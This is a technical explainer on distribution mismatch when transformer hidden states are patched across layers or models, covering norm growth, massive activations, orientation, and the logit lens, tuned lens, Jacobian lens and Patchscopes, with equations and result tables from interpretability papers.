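# Distribution mismatch when hidden states are patched across layers or models

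## Why a hidden state can be out of place in another layer or model

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, which every layer revises. People can't tell what a hidden state contains by looking at the numbers, so interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have tried having a language model describe it in words. They copy a hidden state from one computation into another, at a different layer or in a different model, and treat the resulting text as a description of the state.

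During training, the receiving layer's weights adapted to hidden states with a certain typical norm, mean and arrangement of meaningful directions. A patched state may share none of these properties. This difference is called distribution mismatch, and when it is large, the output may reflect the mismatch or the receiving model's own biases more than the information in the patched state.

### The residual stream and patching

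A layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next as

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \text{Attention}_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{Norm}(\hat h_\ell)).$$

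Both sublayers add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises this sum once more and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The function Norm comes before each sublayer, an arrangement that goes by the name of pre-norm. In its commonest form, RMSNorm, it is

$$\text{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}},$$

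where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the norm (length) of the vector, $d$ the number of its coordinates and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant. Double the length of $h$ and the result hardly changes. A learned gain then multiplies each coordinate separately. LayerNorm, the older form, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. In either form the normalisation applies only to the copy that enters the sublayer. The stream itself, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out, never passes through it between layers, so its length is free to build up.

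Patching means replacing a hidden state in one forward pass with a vector from another. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the operation a general notation. The source is $(S, i, M, \ell)$: a prompt $S$, a position $i$ in it, the donor model $M$ and the source layer $\ell$. The target is $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$: a second prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ of its placeholder token, an adapter $f$, the receiving model $M^*$ and the target layer $\ell^*$. The operation is then

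$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

after which the receiving model carries on as usual. Suppose $S$ is a newspaper paragraph and $T$ is "Tell me about X". One takes the state at the paragraph's last token after layer 20, puts it in place of the state at "X" after layer 3, and lets the model continue the text. The adapter $f$ may be the identity, which changes nothing, or a learned affine map, or something more elaborate. If the two models have vectors of different widths, it has to convert one width to the other.

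When $f$ is the identity, the patched vector can have the wrong length, mean or orientation for the target layer or model. Even if all three match, patching still puts the vector in a different prompt from the one that produced it.

### Length

In 2023 two researchers ran dozens of short texts, most of them written by GPT-4, through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and position. They excluded the first position, which holds an end-of-text marker and whose norm follows a different curve. From layer 5 to layer 41 the norm grew exponentially, by a nearly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer. At least a good part of this growth comes from the weights. The attention matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the MLPs of layers 30 to 43 produced outputs that grew from layer to layer even when given random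 vectors of standard size.

It is less certain why training would produce such weights. Their best guess was that overshadowing is easier than deleting. To delete something from the stream, a layer must add its exact negative, but the size of that negative depends on the stream's length, which normalisation removes from the layer's input. If the layer instead adds new material at a slightly larger size, the old material becomes smaller by comparison. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes the related point that the sum of $L$ unrelated contributions of length 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so a later layer needs an output of about that size to overwrite the sum.

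Srivastava and Kanan (2026) offer a different interpretation in *LayerRoPE*. In 16 models from nine families, they found that the normalisation gains grow with depth and change direction. They interpret the growth as a learned code for the layer's position in the stack. The growth fits both accounts, because a layer that has to produce larger outputs could do so through larger gains. The change of direction is harder to explain by overshadowing.

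Newer models also show this growth, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports a growth factor per layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares an early layer with a late one at the last token of arithmetic problems. The average per-layer figure below is the nth root of the total growth it reports, where n is the number of layers from the early one to the late one.

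| Model | Growth in norm per layer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | layers 5 to 41, the 2023 measurement |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.6% | 3.7 times from layer 4 to 28, Kumar and colleagues |
| GPT-J 6B | 5.8% | 3.1 times from layer 4 to 24, Kumar and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | Dhor and Chen |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 8.8 times from layer 4 to 28, Kumar and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | Dhor and Chen |
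| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | Dhor and Chen |

If hidden states grew evenly across layers at the Qwen rate, their length would increase by a factor of about 17 over ten layers. Length also differs between models. The three models that Kumar and colleagues measured all have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, but their absolute norms differ by factors of 4.8 to 20.1.

Such figures depend heavily on what one measures. *The residual growth landscape*, a non-peer-reviewed survey of 43 open models, divides the last layer's norm by the first layer's and finds ratios from 5 (OLMo-2) to 2,747 (Qwen3-1.7B), unrelated to model size. Its ratio for GPT-2 XL is 510, whereas steady growth of 4.5% per layer over 48 layers would give about 8. The steady rate describes only the middle of that network. The first and last layers, perhaps along with the unusual opening token, probably account for the rest of the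 increase.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the norms of hidden states within a single layer cluster tightly around one value, and more tightly in wider models. A hidden state patched in from thirty layers away therefore has a norm well outside the layer's usual range, far enough for a statistical test to detect.

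### What a wrong length does

The scale of a patched state still matters even though every sublayer normalises its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in a pre-norm model, the next computation depends on a state's direction far more than on its scale. This is true of the sublayer's input, but not of the next step, which adds the sublayer's output to the unnormalised state.

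A norm that grows by 4.5% per layer increases by a factor of $1.045^{30} \approx 3.7$ over thirty layers. Suppose a state at an early layer has norm 100, and the sublayer there adds an update of norm 20 at right angles to it. The update turns the state by $\arctan(20/100)$, about 11 degrees. If a state from thirty layers later, with norm 375, is patched into the same place, the sublayer normalises its input and so still produces an update of norm 20. That update turns the patched state by $\arctan(20/375)$, about 3 degrees. Four such updates, each at right angles to everything before it, would turn the original state by 22 degrees and the patched state by 6.

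*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes the same mechanism as a general flaw of pre-norm models, because tokens in ordinary text also differ in norm and a layer can match its output only to the average. The discrepancy is larger in patching. The layers after $\ell^*$ normally transform the placeholder's state into something the rest of the prompt can use, but when the state's norm is too large, they change it much less. Later tokens that attend to the placeholder are not affected in the same way, because attention uses a normalised copy of the state, so the information they receive has its usual scale. The harm is to the placeholder's own states in later layers, and it is worst when the readout comes directly from that position.

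The example simplifies by placing the update at a right angle to the state. An update of length 20 at a right angle to a state of length 100 lengthens the state to only 102. For the state to grow by 4.5%, the update would need a small component in the state's direction. That component lengthens the state without changing its direction.

A short early state patched into a late layer has the opposite problem. Suppose updates grow in proportion to the norms of the native states, so that a layer that normally receives states of norm 375 adds updates of norm 75. Each update still turns a native state by about 11 degrees, but the first update turns a patched state of norm 100 by $\arctan(75/100)$, or about 37 degrees. After four updates, the patched state has turned by 56 degrees, compared with 22 for a native state. The late layers have then added a component larger than the original patched state,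 so the readout depends heavily on them. In real models the effect is often milder, because late updates do not always grow in proportion to the states. Csordás and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and found that a layer's contribution, relative to the stream, falls sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers.

Rescaling the vector to the norm typical of the target layer fixes both problems and leaves the vector's direction unchanged.

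### Average offset and massive activations

Hidden states have a nonzero mean. Write a state at layer $\ell$ as $h = \mu_\ell + \delta$, where $\mu_\ell$ is the average over many texts and $\delta$ is the part specific to this token in this text. When $h$ is copied to layer $\ell^*$, it still contains $\mu_\ell$ instead of $\mu_{\ell^*}$. The difference $\mu_\ell - \mu_{\ell^*}$ is the same for every state copied between these two layers, whatever the text, so it can push all the readouts towards the same words. A constant shift in the adapter is enough to remove this difference.

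At some token positions, a few coordinates make up nearly the whole offset. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a single coordinate whose size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly a thousand times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four at a time, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the opening token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These activations appear suddenly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and hardly vary with the input.

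The model still depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the numbers to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The numbers therefore behave like constants that the network has stored in tokens with little meaning.

Replacing an opening token's state with one from the middle of a sentence removes the constants from the target prompt, much as in the zeroing experiment. Copying an opening token's state into the middle of a sentence adds the constants there. LLaMA2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and RMSNorm scales every vector to a length of 64. In a vector with one entry of 2,600, a typical entry of 0.2 therefore shrinks to at most 0.005, and the information in the other coordinates nearly vanishes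 from the sublayer's input. Later tokens also direct most of their attention to positions with massive activations, as Sun and colleagues showed, so the copied state would draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

These outliers also don't seem to be specific to one model. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models to early feed-forward blocks (MLPs), after which the residual stream carries them to later layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent them through architecture by giving two small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the outlier reappeared inside that channel.

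### Orientation

Multiplying a hidden state by a number can correct a mismatch in length, and adding a vector can correct an offset. A mismatch in orientation is harder to correct. A direction in the residual stream has meaning only because some weights write along it and others respond to it, and if all of these weights were rotated together, the model's output would stay the same.

*SliceGPT* (2024) used this freedom to compress models, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a short proof. Take any rotation matrix $Q$ and replace every state $h$ by $Qh$. To do so, multiply the embeddings and all matrices that write to the stream by $Q$ from the left, and multiply every matrix $W$ that takes its input from the stream by $Q^\top$ from the right. A rotation preserves length, so $\text{Norm}(Qh) = Q\,\text{Norm}(h)$. The sublayer then computes

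$$WQ^\top Q\,\text{Norm}(h) = W\,\text{Norm}(h),$$

exactly as before. The two models give the same output on every text, and their hidden states point in different directions.

Two separately trained models start from different random weights, and learning to predict text well does not by itself give them the same coordinate system, because every rotated copy of a model predicts equally well. If the two coordinate systems differed by an arbitrary rotation, the models' directions for the same concept would typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, so they would be unrelated. The donor's vector would then act as noise in the receiving model, or as some other concept whose direction happens to be nearby.

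The symmetry assumes RMSNorm with the gains folded into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm allows only rotations that map the all-ones direction to itself or its negative. If a model also normalises the outputs of its sublayers, with a separate gain for each coordinate, the symmetry fails for most rotations. Even then, reordering the coordinates along with their gains has no effect, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1415 in one model to correspond to coordinate 1415 in another. In LLaMA2-13B, a close relative of the 7B model, the massive activations are in coordinates 2100 and 4743.

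Two hidden-state spaces can share a lot of structure without sharing coordinates. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the maps fitted best between layers at the same relative depth. But someone still has to estimate the relation between the spaces from data, and the adapter has to apply it.

The problem is smaller between layers of a single model. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same $Q$ must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, because all layers add to one sum. The layers therefore share their axes, but they may use them differently. Srivastava and Kanan plotted the gains in LLaMA-2 7B, which trace an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last, nearly all of it due to around 1% of the coordinates. Layer 5 therefore applies different gains to a state patched in from layer 25,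 then passes it to sublayer weights trained on the states usually found at layer 5.

### Surrounding context

A vector could match the target layer in every statistical respect and still be out of place because the surrounding tokens have changed. In the source prompt, later layers would have continued to draw information from the words around it. After patching, they draw on "Tell me about" instead. Patching also doesn't remove every effect of the placeholder. The layers below $\ell^*$ have already processed the token "X", and positions after it have already attended to those early states, so from $\ell^*$ onwards the receiving model works with both the patched vector and traces of "X".

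Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that cutting the state off from its source has the benefit of preventing further information in the source prompt from leaking into the answer. But they caution that the layers after the patch can contribute knowledge of their own, so a correct answer shows that the information can be decoded with the receiving model's help, but not that the vector contained all of it.

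How much that caution matters depends on what one hopes to learn. The easiest thing to recover is the token's identity, meaning which word stood at the position. Abstract content, such as a passage's topic or gist, or an attribute that only the context supplies, is harder. For example, in a story where Paris is the neighbour's elderly dog, the token is "Paris", and the abstract content includes a dog, its age and perhaps a domestic scene. If the receiving model is given the state at "Paris" and answers "the capital of France", the context may have been missing from the vector, or it may have been present but lost because the vector fit the receiving model poorly. Either way, the model can fill the gap with its general knowledge about the word and answer just as fluently.

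## Reading middle layers through the final layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to translate a middle-layer hidden state into words is to feed it directly into the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens, after logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens. In patching terms, the source is a middle layer, the target is the output step, and the adapter is the identity.

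Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the lens omits. Let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The model's real output scores are

$$\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)\,W_U,$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

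$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Because of the normalisation, the state's length makes almost no difference to the result. A wrong average or a wrong orientation does.

### Where the logit lens works and where it fails

In GPT-2 XL, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then something close to the model's final prediction, often long before the last layer. After the words "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". But some words became the top guess only in the very last layers, as when the model had to copy the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text.

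The lens can work because all layers add to the same sum and so tend to use the same axes. The blog post suggests that training also helps, because penalising large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

The logit lens worked poorly in some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even when extended to run the hidden state through the last layer as well.

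The logit lens is inaccurate partly because it drops the later layers' combined contribution, which isn't zero on average. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's output probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's real output probabilities, averaged the same way. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how poorly one distribution approximates another. Averaging cancels whatever is specific to one text, so any remaining gap is a consistent preference for certain words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

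Hidden states also differ in orientation across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states, meaning how the coordinates vary together, between layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominate the raw comparison. With those removed, the covariances become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. The final layer's covariance also often differs sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it applies the final layer's output step to every state.

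### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with one affine map per layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ re-expresses the state in the final layer's coordinates. The model itself stays frozen. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and adjusts the map to minimise

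$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output distribution for the same position. This took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps for one model took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

On models from 2023 with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. It also had consistently lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a lens predicts the actual next token). A map fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a small loss. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), which is decent evidence that the maps' matrices correct for drift. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3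 bits per byte of added loss.

But a trained map can add its own computation to the translation. When hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, each $A_\ell$ has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, and it might combine clues into an answer before the model does. The readout would then contain information that the model doesn't yet use at that layer.

Belrose and colleagues' training objective is a partial defence, because it trains the map to reproduce the model's output and doesn't reward it for finding a correct answer that the model doesn't give. They also ran two causal checks. In the first, they searched for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, then erased each one from the model's own hidden states by setting the component along it to its average. (Setting it to zero could itself have created an abnormal state.) At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the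 lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model.

The second check tested whether the lens's output and the model's output also change in the same way when the hidden state changes. For one token at a time, the state's components along the ten most influential directions were replaced with components from a different text. The changes in the two outputs were more alike at later layers, and at every layer of Pythia 160M they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

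These checks rule out a lens that relies on features the model doesn't use, but they don't show at which layer the model computes its answer. Suppose layer 18 holds a clue that the model turns into the answer at layer 30. Erasing the clue at layer 18 still changes the final output, and a lens that infers the answer from the clue passes both tests.

Later evidence suggests that such jumps happen. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the tuned lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model has to infer "Mars" to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but lower in the ranking. They also found that, in the first third of the network, $A_\ell$ was still effectively the identity and almost all of the difference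 from the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every text, the improved predictions at those depths are not evidence about the particular hidden state.

### What least squares does to variation

The tuned lens learns its affine map by matching predictions, but one can also fit such a map by matching vectors. Given pairs of source states $h$ and desired target states, least squares chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average squared distance between $Wh + b$ and the target state.

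Take a single coordinate. Let the source value $x$ have mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, let the target value $y$ have $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The best-fitting line is

$$\hat y = \mu_y + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x - \mu_x).$$

The mean of $\hat y$ over all inputs is $\mu_y$, and its standard deviation is $|\rho|\,\sigma_y$. With a correlation of 0.6, the outputs have 60% of the target's standard deviation and 36% of its variance. If the target has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, a source value two standard deviations above the source mean maps to 62, while a target value two standard deviations above the target mean is 70.

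The fit shrinks its outputs because predictions closer to the mean have smaller errors when they're wrong. Dividing the deviation by 0.6 would restore the spread, but it would raise the average squared error from 64% to 80% of the target's variance, so least squares never gives that solution.

With many coordinates, the same is true along every direction. The output's variance is the target's variance times $R^2$, the share of that variance that the source predicts linearly. Suppose the target states have a mean of length 60 and typically deviate from it by 80 at a right angle, which gives a norm of 100. If $R^2$ is 0.36 in every direction, the deviation shrinks to 48 and the norm to $\sqrt{60^2 + 48^2} \approx 77$. The map matches the mean exactly, but its outputs are almost a quarter too short. They are also too similar to each other, with the typical cosine between two unrelated states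 rising from 0.36 to 0.61.

Correcting one mismatch can therefore create another, here in the norm. Rescaling the outputs fixes the norm but can't restore the balance between directions. Suppose the source predicts which word stands at a position with a correlation of 0.95, but whether "Paris" is a city or a dog with a correlation of only 0.3. The map keeps 95% of the spread along the first direction and 30% along the second, so the mapped vector is close to an average "Paris", and multiplying it by 1.3 doesn't change that. This loss of balance follows from the formula and is not an experimental result. The argument also assumes that the distinctions of interest are the poorly predicted ones, which would have to be measured for each map.

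The derivation doesn't carry over directly to the tuned lens, which is trained to minimise KL divergence, but the lens shows a similar effect at early layers. Where the hidden state predicts little, the constant largely determines the readouts and moves them all towards the same words.

### Why one token is often too little

Even a perfectly fitted lens returns a ranked list of single tokens. Each score measures how well the state lines up with one token's vector, so a concept with no single-token name can appear only in pieces. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Llama-3.1-8B should identify "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but a single-token lens at layer 24 can show only "black", at rank 8, and that token would also fit "black coffee". Adding the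 vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same sum.

A readout also loses the relations between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. For the elderly dog named Paris, a list might contain "dog" and "old" without showing that "old" describes the dog.

Another problem with using the output step for this purpose is that it predicts the next token. At the end of a sentence, that token may be a full stop, no matter how much other information the hidden state contains. A lens can therefore match the output well by predicting the full stop, without revealing anything about the topic.

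### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with one computed from the model's own gradients. If one nudges a hidden state at layer $\ell$ slightly, the final-layer states at that position and at later positions shift in response. To a first approximation, the shift is a matrix, called the Jacobian, times the nudge. They averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

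$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity recovers the logit lens. Like the tuned lens's matrix, $J_\ell$ corrects for changes of orientation between layers, but it isn't trained to anticipate the answer. Because the average includes later positions, the top words are those the state makes the model more likely to say at some point, perhaps much later.

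The comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a known one-token concept that is neither in the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) recovered these concepts best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. The tuned lens did worst overall, and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was worst through most of the network. On the multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens's direction for a concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the other lenses' directions.

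The J-lens still misses a great deal, so a word's absence from its readout is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks that content. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the averaged matrix fails to read it. A small set of J-lens directions (up to about 25) never accounts for more than 10% of a hidden state's variance. In one test, a past-tense sentence moved a separate tense detector by six standard deviations while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

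Outside tests of the J-lens have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and concludes that the lens is useful but limited for investigating odd model behaviour. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny, and the logit lens was first shown to work on the GPT-2 family, so the result may not apply to large models. But it is evidence against assuming that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every model.

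*R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) targets the noisy early layers by changing only how gradients flow backwards. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, the method treats the RMSNorm scale factor and some of the gating inside the MLPs as constants when computing gradients.

### Reading whole phrases

Gurnee and colleagues also built two lenses for longer expressions. For the template lens, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that stop just before each word would naturally come next. To get a direction for a word, they averaged the hidden states at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for all words, and adjusted for the covariance. This works however many tokens the word has. The template lens could read "blackmail" where the J-lens gave "black" and "ext". Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky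 with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method finds what predicts an upcoming word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

Their oracle lens replaces the fixed word list with two trained models, one that proposes phrases and another that turns phrases into template directions. Given faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which correctly described the bug. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases together accounted for an average of 31% of the covariance-adjusted variance.

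Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs no extra trained model. It takes top-ranked tokens from the J-lens or R-lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete each one with the source prompt in context. To score a candidate such as "black hole", it places the phrase in a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and takes the hidden states from that sentence. It then subtracts their usual average and maps the result to the layer under study with penalised least squares. This step also shrinks weak directions. If the J-lens matrix scales a direction by $\sigma$, the step multiplies that direction by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Because the resulting lengths mean little, the final score compares only directions.

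They tested this on 2,400 fill-in prompts, each hinting at a multi-token concept without naming it. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the concept ranked in the top ten at at least one of the middle layers tested. For the last two columns, they added the right concept to the candidates.

| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens | With J-lens, concept supplied | Template lens, concept supplied |
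|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 80.8 |

Most failures occur because the right phrase is never among the candidates. In the two largest models, the template lens scores nearly as well when its word list includes the concept, so its main limitation there is that the list covers only 25.7% of the targets.

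A plausible candidate from Concept Lens may come from the prompt and owe little to the hidden state, because the model sees the source prompt when it completes a phrase. Given the right first token, it reached the full concept in 89.9% of cases. The scoring step does depend on the hidden state. With the candidates held fixed, substituting the hidden state from a paired prompt moved the ranking towards that prompt's concept. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also brought the partner answer into the model's top ten and pushed the original answer out in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with 1.4% to 9.8% for template directions. But Gong and colleagues concede that a model given a prompt that implies "black hole" may not represent that concept on the way to its answer, so some of the misses may not be errors of the lens.

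## Moving a state between layers of one model: Patchscopes

The lenses send a hidden state to the output step, which can only return a ranked list of tokens. Patchscopes, published in 2024, instead sends the state back into the model, at a placeholder token in a prompt designed to draw out a description. The layers after the patch turn the state into text, and the model can answer in whole sentences. The framework also allows a different receiving model, but the experiments below use the same model as source and receiver. Their adapter is the identity, which leaves the state's norm, mean and orientation uncorrected, so the fit depends on the choice of target layer.

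### The token-identity prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain the method with the source text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". They want to know whether the state at "It" already encodes what the pronoun refers to.

1. They run the model on the source text and save the hidden state at "It" after layer 4.
2. They can transform the saved state with an adapter, but here they leave it unchanged.
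3. They run the model on a second prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", as far as the target layer.
4. They replace the state at "?" with the saved one and let the remaining layers run.

The target prompt uses arbitrary words to set up a pattern of repetition, so a model that continues the pattern should name whatever the placeholder stands for. In this example the model outputs "Patchscopes". That word doesn't appear in the target prompt, and the researchers had only just coined it, so the model could hardly have guessed it. The information must have come through the patched vector.

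### Decoding the next token

The first large test measured how well intermediate states predict the model's own next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B on 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. They patched the state at the end of each passage into the same layer as the model processed a token-identity prompt. Their main score, precision@1, is the share of passages for which the readout's top token matches the model's normal top token.

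From layer 10 upwards, the token-identity prompt beat the logit lens and a "tuned lens" in all four models, with gains of up to 98% around layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did poorly, with the prompt about level with the logit lens and the tuned lens slightly better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected weak results there because the model is still gathering context. The choice of example words made little difference in LLaMA2, but a prompt with only padding before the placeholder generally did worse.

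A state patched at equal depth has the norm, mean and orientation that the layer normally receives. It also passes through the model's remaining layers, which a lens skips. If it enters a 40-layer model after layer 15, another 25 layers process it. The model may therefore complete a prediction that the state at layer 15 only made possible. A trained lens can cause the same difficulty by working out an answer early, but here the extra computation comes from the model's own layers.

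The "tuned lens" in this comparison also differs from the original. Belrose and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce the model's output probabilities, which penalises only errors that change those probabilities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead used least squares to match the last layer's hidden states, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Least squares also penalises errors according to their size in the hidden state, even if they barely affect the predicted words, so a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the fit.

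The original maps were also trained on more data, about 65 million tokens, while the least-squares maps were fitted to 10,000 pairs of states. In GPT-J, each coordinate of the output depends on 4,096 weights and a constant, so there are about 2.4 examples per unknown. If the inputs were normally distributed and the regression had no penalty on large weights, the squared error on new passages would be about 70% higher than that of the best possible affine map. The comparison shows that the prompt beats the least-squares maps, but not whether it would beat the original tuned lens.

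The baseline is closer to the method in *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), which fits a least-squares matrix, without a constant term, from each layer to every later one. In 48-layer GPT-2, these maps beat the identity by more than 20% in precision@1 at every layer up to 44, so a least-squares map can still be a large improvement on no adapter. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the paper also alternates linear jumps with runs of the model's real layers. Some of these mixtures predicted the output better than one jump to the end, which fits the idea that the real layers add something a linear map can't. But the paper only fits maps from earlier layers to later ones, and Patchscopes often moves a late state back to an early layer.

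### Extracting facts about a subject

In a second test on GPT-J, Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked whether they could extract a fact about a subject from the subject's hidden state alone. For example, they took the state at "States" from a passage that mentions the United States and patched it over "x" in "The largest city in x". They counted the answer as correct if "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. They kept only facts that GPT-J could produce when prompted normally, and for each fact they sampled five passages that mention the subject.

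This left 12 tasks with 1,453 examples. The baseline was a logistic-regression probe, a simple classifier trained to choose the answer from the hidden state. Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six tasks and significantly worse on one. The table gives the percent accuracy on these seven tasks, averaged over source layers.

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| A company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
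| The country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| A country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| What a tool does | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| A fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| A substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| An object's general category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

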